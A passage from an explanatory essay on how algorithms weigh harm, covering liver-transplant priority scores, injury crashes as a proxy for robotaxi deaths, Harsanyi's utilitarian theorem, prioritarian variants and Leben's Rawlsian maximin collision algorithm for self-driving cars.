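According to the BBC, NHS Blood and Transplant says in its defence that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Its own figures give this some support. Within a year of joining the list, 10.9% of the adults who joined in the three years to March 2017 had died or had left it because their condition worsened, compared with 8.6% of those who joined between March 2018 and September 2024. This improvement came even though the share who had a transplant within a year fell, from 71% among those who joined in the last year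 of the earlier period to 61% among those who joined in 2023/24.

The advantage is smaller after two years, at 11.1% against 12.9%. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the score's effect from those of other changes, including the pandemic and the move from regional to national sharing, which Narayanan and colleagues think may explain some of the benefit. Survival a year after the operation did not change significantly, as one would expect if the score mainly measures urgency.

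There is a reasonable argument for giving priority to urgency, since someone likely to survive two more years may get a later liver, while someone with nine months left probably won't. But this is a reason for a different rule from the one the score's name describes. It also doesn't help a young patient whose score stays too low as her disease gets worse.

### Injury crashes as a measure of deaths

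Robotaxi operators report several outcomes, including crashes that cause any injury, cause a serious injury, or deploy an airbag, as well as insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) collects results from studies of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against the company for property damage and two for bodily injury, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

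Both studies date from 2024. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver, which is still a short distance for measuring how often fatal crashes happen. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average 0.25 fatal crashes in 25.3 million miles, and would have a 78% chance of having none. Over 170.7 million miles, its chance of having none would still be 18%. That chance would fall to 5% only at about 300 million miles.

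Injury claims provide much more information over the same distance. Waymo's cars had two, a 92% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 25. If Waymo's cars were no safer, the chance of two or fewer claims would be less than one in 100 million, ignoring any error in the estimate for human drivers. Researchers can detect a real difference in a common outcome after far fewer miles than in a rare one, which statisticians describe as having more power.

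More miles will not completely solve the problem, because the software changes. Jang points out that Waymo's system in mid-2024 did not carry the same risk as its system a year earlier. By the time a fleet has driven far enough for a useful count of deaths, software no longer in use will have driven many of those miles.

Researchers who try to predict severe injuries directly have very few cases to learn from. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, used 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator, a very small fraction of which involved severe injuries. They generated artificial records of the rarer injury classes and kept those that a set of models trained only on real crashes rated as credible. These records can help a program recognise the conditions in which injuries happen, but they provide no evidence of how often people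 die in crashes.

When injuries fall, deaths may not fall as much, because some kinds of crash are much deadlier than others. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 low-speed injury crashes that kill 1 person in total and 20 high-speed ones that kill 4. An automated fleet driving the same distance has 200 low-speed injury crashes and 40 high-speed ones. If each kind of crash is as deadly as it was with human drivers, injury crashes fall by 76% but deaths rise from 5 to about 8.

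Real crashes vary in this way. Azim, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Canopy to Collision*, studied American crashes in which a vehicle hit a tree. People without seat belts were nearly three times as likely to die or suffer an incapacitating injury, and speeding and impaired drivers also made severe outcomes more likely. Automated cars can keep to the speed limit and don't have a driver who might be drunk, so they might reduce deaths even more than injuries. But a rare software fault at high speed could add deaths without changing the injury count much.

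Deaths could rise despite Waymo's 80% fall in injury crashes only if its average remaining injury crash were more than five times as deadly as a human driver's. That is possible but would be surprising. The injury figures are therefore good evidence that deaths have fallen, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### When the records are biased

A proxy can also have a sensible target and horizon but rely on records that count some people's harm less fully than others'. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas the operators of automated cars must report theirs to the federal regulator, so a direct comparison would make automated cars look worse than they are. The study of 7.1 million Waymo miles adjusted for this and for differences in vehicles and roads, but the size of the adjustment is an estimate. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, but they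 miss people who are hurt and never claim. Liability claims also leave out harm for which nobody holds the insured vehicle responsible.

Accurate records can mismeasure harm when the events they record reflect unequal treatment. The hospital's cost records could be correct to the dollar and still understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues note the same problem with programs that predict crime, since recorded crime partly reflects where the police look.

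Biased records could change the result in the six-person case. If the program's data omit three in ten collisions with cyclists, at every level of severity, its estimate of the chance of hitting the cyclist falls from 0.25 to 0.175. Its estimates of the cyclist's chances of death and of serious injury both fall from 0.10 to 0.07. With a serious injury weighted at 0.105 of a death, swerving now scores 0.077 instead of 0.111. The barrier still scores 0.083, so the car swerves towards the cyclist, who is in more danger than the program calculates.

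### How to test a proxy

Social scientists use the word "construct" for the thing they want to measure, and a measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct. Narayanan and colleagues use the term "target-construct mismatch" for when a program predicts something different from what its designers care about. Designers can look for such mismatches in several ways, some without data.

The easiest check is to compare the proxy's definition with a list of what the harm includes. The patient group did this in 2015 when it asked what happened to the years after the fifth. The same check would show that MAIS3+ does not distinguish deaths from broken ribs.

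Another test is to compare the proxy with a separate measure of the harm, group by group. Let R be the score, Y the separate measure, and B and W two groups of people. The score is equally well calibrated for both groups if

E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W]

The test requires people with the same score to have the same average Y, whichever group they belong to. The cost-based score roughly passed when Y was cost and failed when Y was illness. A developer who checks a program only against the quantity it predicts therefore won't notice if that quantity is the wrong one to predict. A separate measure of illness can also be flawed. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so if Black patients see doctors less often, their true disadvantage may be larger than the study found. The laboratory results are useful because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion.

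Designers can also change one fact about an imaginary case and see whether the score moves in a sensible direction. Adding cancer to a liver patient's record should not lengthen her predicted survival on the waiting list. Designers of a crash planner could raise the impact speed, or replace a car's occupant with a cyclist, and check that the predicted harm goes up.

The slowest test is to wait for the outcome. With longer follow-up, researchers could recalculate the liver scores over ten years and see how many patients change rank. For robotaxis, they could check whether fleets and types of road with fewer injury crashes also have fewer deaths. Until enough deaths occur for that comparison, the link between injuries and deaths remains an assumption based on human drivers.

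Passing all these tests would show that a proxy measures what its designers chose to measure, but not that they chose well. One purpose of the American care programmes is to save money, so predicted cost was a reasonable target for a manager with that aim. Laboratory results cannot determine how much saving money should count against treating the sickest patients.

The liver score raises a similar question, which is whether thirty extra years for a young person should outweigh ten for someone who will otherwise die sooner. Better data could show how many years a transplant adds to the young person's life, but it could not answer that question. Narayanan and colleagues discuss one remedy, constraining the program so that the ages of its recipients match society's ideals, but somebody would first have to decide what those ideals are. A transplant consultant quoted in their essay says patients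 find the present ranking especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through drinking. Survival data cannot establish whether the cause of a patient's disease should affect their ranking.

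## Adding up expected harm and choosing the smallest total

The simplest way to combine people's interests is to add up everybody's expected harm and choose the option with the smallest total. For an option a, the total is

T(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ(a) · hₖ

Here pᵢₖ(a) is the probability that person i suffers outcome k if the program chooses a, and hₖ is the harm of that outcome. This formula gives the six-person totals above if we count a death as 1.

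The rule is easy to compute. A program can work out each person's expected harm separately, and it can leave out anyone whose risk is the same under every option, because that person adds the same amount to every total. The moral case for the rule comes mainly from two arguments by the economist John Harsanyi.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed a test for impartial judgement. Someone has to choose for a group without knowing which member she is, and she has an equal chance of being each. If the group has N members and Uᵢ is the utility of member i's position, her expected utility is

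(1/N)·U₁ + (1/N)·U₂ + … + (1/N)·U_N

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that this is also the group's average utility, so a rational chooser picks the option with the highest average. In a group of fixed size, that option also has the highest total utility and, if harm is the only thing at stake, the smallest total harm.

In the six-person case, the chooser has a one-in-six chance of being each person. Her own chance of death is then 0.013 if the car goes straight, 0.005 if it hits the barrier and 0.017 if it swerves. If she feared only death, she would choose the barrier. A passenger who recommended swerving might be protecting himself, but she can't favor herself because she doesn't know whether she is the passenger or the cyclist. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, adds that she would take on each person's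 tastes and attitudes as well as their circumstances, so she must judge a crushed leg by what it means to the cyclist who depends on it.

The argument has had critics from the start. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, report that the philosopher John Rawls rejected the step from ignorance to equal probabilities and thought the chooser would instead guard against the worst position. They also ask who the chooser is once she has set aside all her own preferences.

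A more practical difficulty is that the chooser needs an attitude to risk. Compared with swerving, choosing the barrier lowers her chance of death by 0.012 and raises her chance of serious injury by 0.067. Two equally impartial people could disagree about whether to accept that exchange. Not knowing who she is stops her from favouring herself, but she still has to judge how bad a serious injury is compared with death.

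### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument does without the imagined chooser. It concerns prospects, meaning options with a probability for each possible outcome, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking, which compares prospects for the group as a whole, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

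Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four axioms in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness means that the ranking covers every pair of prospects. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is better than an intermediate outcome if the chance of the worse outcome is small enough.

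From these premises it follows that the moral value W of a prospect is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people involved:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where every weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant. Harsanyi's original version used a weaker Pareto premise, which covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, and he noted that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

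It may seem odd that assumptions about gambling lead to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the step with two people who receive fruit, and it works equally well with injuries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob are both injured or both safe. In a second lottery, the coin decides which one of them is injured. Ann's chance of injury is 0.5 in both lotteries, and so is Bob's. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one lottery, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. Let M stand for how bad an outcome is morally, with M = 0 if nobody is hurt. Expected utility theory then gives

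½·M(both) + ½·0 = ½·M(Ann) + ½·M(Bob)

and therefore M(both) = M(Ann) + M(Bob). Someone who thinks that two injuries are worse than the sum of each alone has to say that the first lottery is worse, although it is worse for nobody.

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. A manufacturer could count its passenger's harm at 1.5 times everyone else's without violating any of the three premises. With the grade 3 injury weight of 0.105, this would raise the barrier's score from 0.083 to 0.124, above the cyclist's 0.111, so the car would swerve towards the cyclist instead. Equal weights would not mean much by themselves either, because the units of each person's utility are arbitrary. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every ranking unchanged.

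Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal treatment from the further premise that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This premise rules out the manufacturer's 1.5, but it assumes that we can compare different people's well-being.

The premises also require everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe two people, A and B, who disagree about which of two events will happen. A gives the first a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. An option would bring A a utility of 20 in the first case and −10 in the second, and the reverse for B. Each expects a utility of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer the option to one that brings them nothing. But they agree only because each expects to gain at the other's expense. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, as these two do, Harsanyi's premises contradict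 one another. A planning program avoids the contradiction by applying its own probabilities to everyone, but the Pareto premise then concerns what people would prefer if they shared the program's estimates, rather than what they actually prefer.

### One setting for every car

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a similar argument for cars in 2017. They asked whether owners should choose how their cars behave in an unavoidable crash or the state should impose one setting on everybody. Their approach is contractarian, which means it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would agree to it.

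Suppose owners can choose between a car that minimises total harm and one that protects its occupants above all. The table gives invented figures for one owner's yearly chance of death, per million.

| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises harm | 10 | 15 |
| Own car protects its occupants | 8 | 13 |

The owner is safer by 2 in a million with the protective car, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a risk of 13 in a million instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Owners who would accept a sacrifice if others did the same also switch to the protective car, because they don't want to be exploited. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes a survey that fits this pattern. People tended to agree that everyone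 would be better off if cars minimised casualties, but they had an incentive to ride in cars that protected them at all costs.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a setting, and that it should be the one that minimises harm. They argue that because nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future accident, each person should assume an equal chance of every position. Minimising harm then gives each person the best prospects. Bracanović quotes their maxim, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

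Gogoll and Müller use Harsanyi's formula, but they treat the ignorance in it as a fact about drivers, whereas Harsanyi imposes it as a moral requirement. That fact is only partly true. Someone who cycles to work every day knows that she is more likely than most people to be the cyclist in a crash, and someone who always drives alone knows that a car minimising harm will tend to protect cars with more people in them over his.

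In a town with a million people who only drive and 100,000 who only cycle, a new setting might lower each cyclist's yearly chance of death by 30 in a million and raise each driver's by 2 in a million. On average, it would prevent three deaths a year and cause two. A person who didn't know which group she belonged to would accept the setting, but a driver who knows she is a driver has no selfish reason to accept it.

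Self-interest supports having a shared rule more clearly than it supports counting everyone equally. A defender can reply that most people walk, drive and perhaps cycle at different times in their lives, and that drivers in the table gain more from escaping the prisoner's dilemma (3 in a million) than they would give up for cyclists (2 in a million). But drivers would do better still under a setting that minimised harm among cars and gave cyclists less weight. Pedestrians and cyclists have no crash setting to give up in exchange, and Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. The case for counting them has to come from impartiality, as in Harsanyi's version.

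Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify killing healthy people for their organs. Bracanović worries about side effects that a utilitarian should count. A publicly known practice of sacrificing some people for others can cause lasting fear, and the usual proxies for crash harm don't include that fear.

### Many small harms and one death

Any harm with a weight above zero can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it, and lowering the weight only raises the number of people required. A program that added up harm with the US injury weights would let one person die to prevent 334 sprained fingers.

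The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepted this consequence in a 1997 article on headaches and human lives. He held that preventing enough mild headaches would be worth an innocent person's death, and he answered the obvious objection by comparing the case to speed limits. A much lower limit would save lives every year, but societies keep the higher one because it is more convenient for a great many people, and few consider this monstrous.

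The continuity axiom gives Norcross some support. It implies that anyone who prefers no headache to a headache, and a headache to death, must accept some tiny chance of death to get rid of the headache. People accept such chances when they drive to a pharmacy. If a million people each take a one-in-a-million chance of dying to cure a headache, on average one will die and a million headaches will be cured.

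But the driving example shows less than Norcross needs. Each person who drives to the pharmacy gets the benefit and carries the risk, whereas in the headache case one person dies and other people benefit. Speed limits fall in between, because fast traffic also kills pedestrians who never drive, though most of the people at risk gain something from the speed. So people's acceptance of driving is good evidence that small risks may be traded for small benefits when both are widely shared, but much weaker evidence that a car may impose a large risk on one cyclist to spare many passengers a jolt.

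On an ordinary trip, a planner that includes travel time in its cost function accepts a tiny risk to everyone nearby in return for arriving sooner. In an emergency, under the same formula, bruises to enough passengers could outweigh a cyclist's life.

### Who bears the risk

The total also stays the same whoever bears the harm. Peter Diamond used this to object to Harsanyi in 1967, with an example that Mongin and Pivato reproduce. Two people, A and B, can each end up with a utility of 1 or 0. Under one option, a coin toss decides which of them gets the 1, and under the other, A always gets it. The expected total is 1 under both options, so Harsanyi's formula ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives B a fair chance.

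A car on a narrow street might have to pass close to one of two cyclists every morning, with the same risk to whichever it chooses. The total expected harm over a year is the same whether the car alternates between them or always passes close to the same one. A program that breaks ties by taking the first option on its list would always choose the same cyclist. Worse, if the left-hand cyclist's risk were slightly lower, the rule of minimizing expected harm would require the car to pass close to her every day.

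Harsanyi gave two replies. The first was that moral choices should meet the same standards of rationality as any others, so the expected utility axioms must apply to them. Amartya Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example tests whether those axioms are rational for moral choices. Mark Machina's example of a mother with one present and two children supports the same point. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the present to one of them, and this preference does not seem irrational.

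Harsanyi's other reply was that B has already had a fair chance. Before anyone knew who would be A and who would be B, each had the same prospects in what he called the "great lottery of life". The reply fits his 1953 argument, but it would excuse too much, because any fixed disadvantage, however avoidable, becomes fair if one imagines a lottery that could have given it to somebody else. Mongin and Pivato note that one can also treat a lottery over who one is differently from a lottery over what happens.

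Unequal risk is also a problem when no two options tie. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* considers the years when automated and human-driven cars share the road. Wealthier people will probably own most automated cars at first. If those cars systematically protect their occupants, poorer people in ordinary cars will bear more of the danger. Berkey therefore combines the aim of reducing harm with a principle that risk should be distributed fairly.

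In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people, including the driver, has strayed into an automated car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car keeps going, there is about a 90% chance that the bus goes over the edge. If the car hits the cliff wall, its one occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. Keeping going therefore leads to roughly 28 expected deaths, compared with little more than 0.1 for hitting the wall, so minimising the total rules out the favouritism that Berkey opposes. But the rule gives no extra weight to people who already face more danger than others, because it counts an extra 0.01 chance of death the same for someone otherwise safe as for someone at risk every day.

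### Giving extra weight to the worse-off

Many defenders of adding respond by changing what they add. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with square roots. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, the square roots add up to 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, they add up to 3.2, so the equal outcome is better even though total well-being is 10 in both cases.

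To put this into the rule, let bᵢ be person i's well-being if nothing happens to them, on a scale where every loss leaves it at zero or above. The total becomes

T(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ(a) · [√bᵢ − √(bᵢ − hₖ)]

If someone with 36 units loses 20, the harm now counts as 6 − 4 = 2. Someone with 100 units would have to lose 36 for the harm to count the same, since 10 − 8 = 2.

A car can't detect how well off the people around it are, so its designers would have to assume the same starting point for everyone. Giving priority to the worse-off then means giving extra weight to larger losses. One simple version squares the harm of each outcome. A death still counts as 1, but a grade 4 injury falls from 0.266 to 0.071, and a sprained finger from 0.003 to 0.000009. It would now take about 111,000 sprained fingers to equal a death. The headache problem remains, because enough minor harms can still outweigh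 a death, but it now takes many more of them.

Squaring outcomes doesn't help with Diamond's objection, because exactly one of the two people loses however the coin lands. To favour the coin toss, the program must first work out each person's expected harm and then square that:

T(a) = Σᵢ [Σₖ pᵢₖ(a) · hₖ]²

If one person is certain to suffer a harm of 1, the score is 1. If two people each have a 0.5 chance of it, the score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so spreading the risk is better.

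The two versions can disagree with the plain total and with each other. In the six-person case with the grade 4 weight, each of the three formulas leads to a different choice. (The scores are comparable only within a row.)

| What the program adds up | Straight | Barrier | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.127 | Swerve |
| Expected value of squared harm | 0.108 | 0.065 | 0.107 | Barrier |
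| Square of each person's expected harm | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.016 | Straight |

Squaring outcomes favours the barrier because the passenger mostly risks injury, while the cyclist has a high chance of death. Squaring each person's expected harm favours going straight because that divides the danger among four people, even though going straight never has the lowest plain total.

Each version also conflicts with one of Harsanyi's premises. Weighting outcomes can go against everybody's interests, as an example from Mongin and Pivato shows. One option gives two people 9 and 81 units of well-being, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Another gives them 25 and 64 in the same way. Each person expects 45 units from the first and 44.5 from the second, so if they care about expected well-being, both prefer the first. But a weighted rule that adds the square roots gets 12 for the first and 13 for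 the second, so it picks the second.

The conflict disappears if people should be cautious with their own well-being too. If each person also values a gamble by its expected square root, the first option is worth 6 to each and the second 6.5, so everyone prefers the option that the weighted rule picks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk respond this way to Sen, who objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from rankings of gambles and needn't measure well-being. They agree with Sen, and conclude that the theorem supports the plain total if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and priority for the worse-off if they should be cautious. Neutrality implausibly makes a fair double-or-nothing bet on all one's well-being as good as keeping what one has.

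Squaring each person's expected harm is harder to reconcile with the theorem. It ranks a coin toss between two equally good outcomes above either outcome. This violates the independence axiom, and also the weaker principle that two options are equally good if they turn out equally well whatever happens. Supporters of the coin toss have to say that a fair chance is valuable in itself, even for the person who loses.

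The square is also an arbitrary choice. If the program instead raised each person's expected harm to a power below about 1.39, the car in the third row would swerve, as it does under the plain total. With the square, the program would accept a very large number of deaths if the risk were spread thinly enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death for each of a million people scores 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, the same as the certain death of one person, although about a thousand people would die.

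## Protecting the person who would fare worst

Squaring each person's expected harm gives the people at greatest risk more influence on the result. Higher powers increase that influence until, at the limit, everyone else's harm matters only for breaking ties. The rule at that limit is maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the philosopher Derek Leben has turned it into a procedure for self-driving cars.

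### The original position

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". People behind the veil don't know what sets them apart from one another, such as their age, ethnicity, religion and career plans, but they have general knowledge of biology, psychology and economics. Rawls called this situation the original position. The people in it distribute primary goods, which everyone needs whatever else they want. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) lists these as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Rawls thought each person would try to make the worst position as good as possible, because they might end up in it.

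Harsanyi's chooser also doesn't know who she is, yet she maximises the average. Leben explains the disagreement with an example in which either six people receive 10 units each, or one of them receives 120 and the rest nothing. A chooser with an equal chance of being each person expects 10 units from the first option and 20 from the second, so she should gamble on the second. Leben accepts this reasoning if she knows how many people get each amount. But he follows Rawls in making the veil "thick", so that it hides this information too. She can't tell whether five people would get nothing or five million would, so she has no probabilities and chooses the safe option.

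Leben's choosers know each pedestrian's chance of survival but not how many pedestrians there are. This restriction is hard to justify for a car, which has already counted them. Leben argues that hiding the numbers makes everybody's interests identical, but giving each chooser an equal chance of being each person already does that, as Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance shows.

Leben's second argument doesn't depend on the veil. In an interview with the podcast host Sean Carroll, he proposed judging moral theories by how well they promote cooperation among self-interested organisms. Adding up people's payoffs fails this test in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 10 and leaves the partner with nothing. Exploitation has the highest total, 10 compared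 with 6 for cooperation, but maximin recommends cooperation because the worst-off person then gets 3. In a crash, however, the passenger and the pedestrians have no joint gain to protect, so maximin's success in these games only indirectly supports using it there.

Rawls's principle also concerned the institutions of a society, whereas Leben applies it to single decisions. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* draws instead on Rawls's idea that answers to fundamental political questions must in principle be acceptable to every reasonable citizen, whatever their moral doctrine. By that standard, showing that people in the original position would choose maximin may not be enough to justify it, since reasonable utilitarians reject maximin.

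### Leben's algorithm

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, applies maximin to probabilities of survival. The program works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each option.
2. Find the lowest probability in each option.
3. Choose the option whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If options tie, set the tied figures aside and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the rest.
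5. If no figures remain and the options still tie, choose at random.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog summary of the paper, illustrates the rule with a car that can brake too late and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. Everyone starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. Braking lowers each pedestrian's chance to 0.05, and swerving lowers the passenger's to 0.01. The lowest chance is higher if the car brakes, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians. On average 3.81 people die, compared with 1.03 if the car swerves. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve.

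### The six-person case

In the six-person case, the lowest survival chance is 0.98 if the car goes straight, 0.97 if it hits the barrier and 0.90 if it swerves. The car therefore goes straight. This leads to 0.08 expected deaths, although hitting the barrier would lead to only 0.03.

Changing the pedestrians' survival chance by two points reverses the choice. The last column uses leximin, a revised rule from Leben's book that sets aside tied figures one at a time.

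| Each pedestrian's survival chance | Expected deaths if the car goes straight | Choice under the 2017 rule | Choice under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.08 | Straight | Straight |
| 0.97 | 0.12 | Straight or barrier, at random | Barrier |
| 0.96 | 0.16 | Barrier | Barrier |

An error of this size is easy to make. The pedestrians' figure falls to 0.96 if their chance of being hit is 0.40 instead of 0.20, or if a collision is twice as deadly as the program estimated.

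Any rule that picks a single option has a point at which a small change reverses the choice. With the plain total, the two options have almost the same expected harm at that point, so a small error adds little harm. By maximin's standard, little is at stake there either, because the worst-off person's prospects barely change, but the expected number of deaths can change a great deal, as it does in the published illustration.

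The result also depends on how the program uses the chance of a collision. In his book, Leben describes a harm value for each person, based on the speed and angle of the impact and the person's protection, age and size. The program calculates the chance of a collision separately and combines it with the harm value. If a program compared only people's chances of surviving a collision, the lowest chances would be 0.90 for going straight, 0.97 for the barrier and 0.60 for swerving, so the car would hit the barrier.

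### How many people are at risk

If there were 400 pedestrians instead of four, each still facing a 0.02 chance of death, going straight would lead to eight expected deaths. Maximin would still go straight, to spare one passenger a 0.03 chance of death. This is the most serious objection to maximin. According to the blog summary, Leben replies that the result seems less strange from behind a thick veil, and that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results when followed consistently. The second reply is true of most rules, but it gives no reason to prefer maximin.

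The 2017 rule ignores how many people are at risk, even when they all have the same chance of survival. If the four pedestrians and the passenger in the published illustration would each have a 0.05 chance when put at risk, the program sets aside all the 0.05s and is left only with people who have a 0.99 chance, so it chooses at random between hitting the four pedestrians and sacrificing the passenger.

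In his book, Leben abandoned that way of breaking ties because of a more basic fault. Suppose one option gives three people payoffs of 1, 2 and 2, and another gives them 1, 1 and 2. The first is better for the second person and worse for nobody, but setting aside every 1 leaves only 2s, so the program treats the options as equal. Leximin sets aside only one 1 from each option, which leaves 2 and 2 against 1 and 2, so it ranks the first option higher.

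Leben proves that leximin never makes this mistake. Leximin lists each option's payoffs from lowest to highest and prefers the option with the higher figure at the first difference. If one option is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, every figure in its list is at least as high as the corresponding figure in the other list, and at least one is higher. The first difference therefore favours the better option.

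Leximin also saves four people over one when their survival chances are equal. Leben argues that the equal suffering of many is worse than that of one person, whoever you turn out to be. But the choosers then need to know how many people share the lowest payoff, which the thick veil hides. The number of people also affects the choice only when the estimated survival chances match exactly, and estimates from sensors seldom will. If the lowest chance is 0.051 under one option and 0.050 under the other, leximin selects the first, however many people each option endangers.

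A designer could treat nearly equal figures as ties. In the six-person case, if differences below 0.015 don't count, going straight and hitting the barrier tie at first. After leximin sets aside one figure from each, the lowest remaining figure is 0.98 for going straight and 1 for hitting the barrier, so the car hits the barrier. This gives the number of people affected some influence again, but the designer has to choose the margin, and the comparisons can become inconsistent. With the same margin, 0.98 ties with 0.97 and 0.97 ties with 0.96, but 0.98 ranks above 0.96.

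Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that these problems stem from the original position. One of his arguments uses the Archimedean property, which, like the continuity axiom, requires people to accept a small enough chance of a terrible outcome in return for a better one. Someone who considered only the worst possible outcome would refuse every such gamble, including the drive to the pharmacy.

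Leben can answer that his choosers are this cautious only about who they will turn out to be. He recommends ordinary expected values for gambles with known odds, and his algorithm uses each person's probability of survival. But the case for maximin then depends entirely on the choosers not knowing how many people are in each position.

Keeling also doubts that the probability of survival is a primary good, even though survival is one. Leben's choosers compare gambles over a primary good, whereas Rawls's compare amounts of it. The difference matters in the published illustration. If the car were certain to kill either the four pedestrians or the passenger, the worst outcome would be death either way, and leximin would save the four. But if the pedestrians each had a 0.05 chance of survival if not saved, and the passenger 0.01, leximin would save the passenger because of that four-point difference,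 even though doing so would add nearly three expected deaths.

### Rewards for being fragile

Maximin protects whoever is least likely to survive, so people can lose its protection by making themselves safer. Leben discusses this objection, which Jesse Kirkpatrick made in *Slate* in 2016. If a car following maximin must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, which seems to penalise him for being responsible. The rule might also encourage motorcyclists to ride without helmets.

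Leben is probably right to dismiss the worry about incentives. Ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas, so a helmet is still worth wearing, just as a seat belt is even though seat belts occasionally injure people.

His answer about fairness is weaker. He says the program does not target or punish anyone, because it aims to raise the lowest chance of survival, and that its choice is fair by definition if people in the original position would pick leximin. But the helmeted rider can accept that nobody meant to punish him and still ask why his precaution should count against him. The appeal to the original position works only if the earlier argument for maximin succeeded.

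Minimizing total expected harm would also mean hitting the helmeted rider, since he is less likely to die. But under maximin, one fragile person can outweigh any number of sturdier ones. Suppose a collision gives a rider without a helmet a 0.40 chance of death, and a helmet reduces this by 30%, to 0.28. (The reductions Kirkpatrick cites range from 22% to 42%.) Maximin would require hitting four riders with helmets to avoid hitting one without, which raises expected deaths from 0.40 to 1.12.

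Extra protection is easier to defend for the many people who are fragile through no choice of their own. Unlike the Munich researchers, Leben allows a car to consider age, along with size, because both affect survival. He rules out race, religion and occupation.

### What survival chances leave out

Health and opportunity are primary goods too, but a scale based on survival chances gives no weight to injuries. Leben uses survival as a stand-in for health in crashes, partly because there are large databases of fatal collisions, and says he is willing to revise the scale.

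In the six-person case, counting injuries as well as deaths does not change the choice. If a serious injury again counts as *w* deaths, the worst-off person's expected harm is 0.02 + 0.10w when the car goes straight. The barrier and swerving each endanger only one person, so that person's expected harm equals the total, which is 0.03 + 0.50w for the barrier and 0.10 + 0.10w for swerving.

Going straight has the lowest figure for the worst-off person at every weight, although it never has the lowest total. If the car could only hit the barrier or swerve, the better option would depend on the measure of harm. Judged by survival chances, the barrier is better for the worst-off person, but swerving is better once *w* exceeds 0.175, the same threshold as for the plain total.

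Leben suggests, with some hesitation, that a program could favour people with more healthy years ahead by multiplying each person's survival chance by their remaining QALYs. In his example, a person with 30 QALYs left and a 0.5 chance of survival scores 15, while a person with 5 left and a 0.8 chance scores 4.

Maximin can do the reverse. Suppose the car must hit one of two people, and whoever it misses is certain to survive. If it hits the first, the first has 15 expected QALYs and the second has 5, so the lowest figure is 5. If it hits the second, the first has 30 and the second has 4, so the lowest figure is 4. Under maximin, the car therefore hits the first person, who loses 15 expected QALYs, to spare the second a loss of 1.

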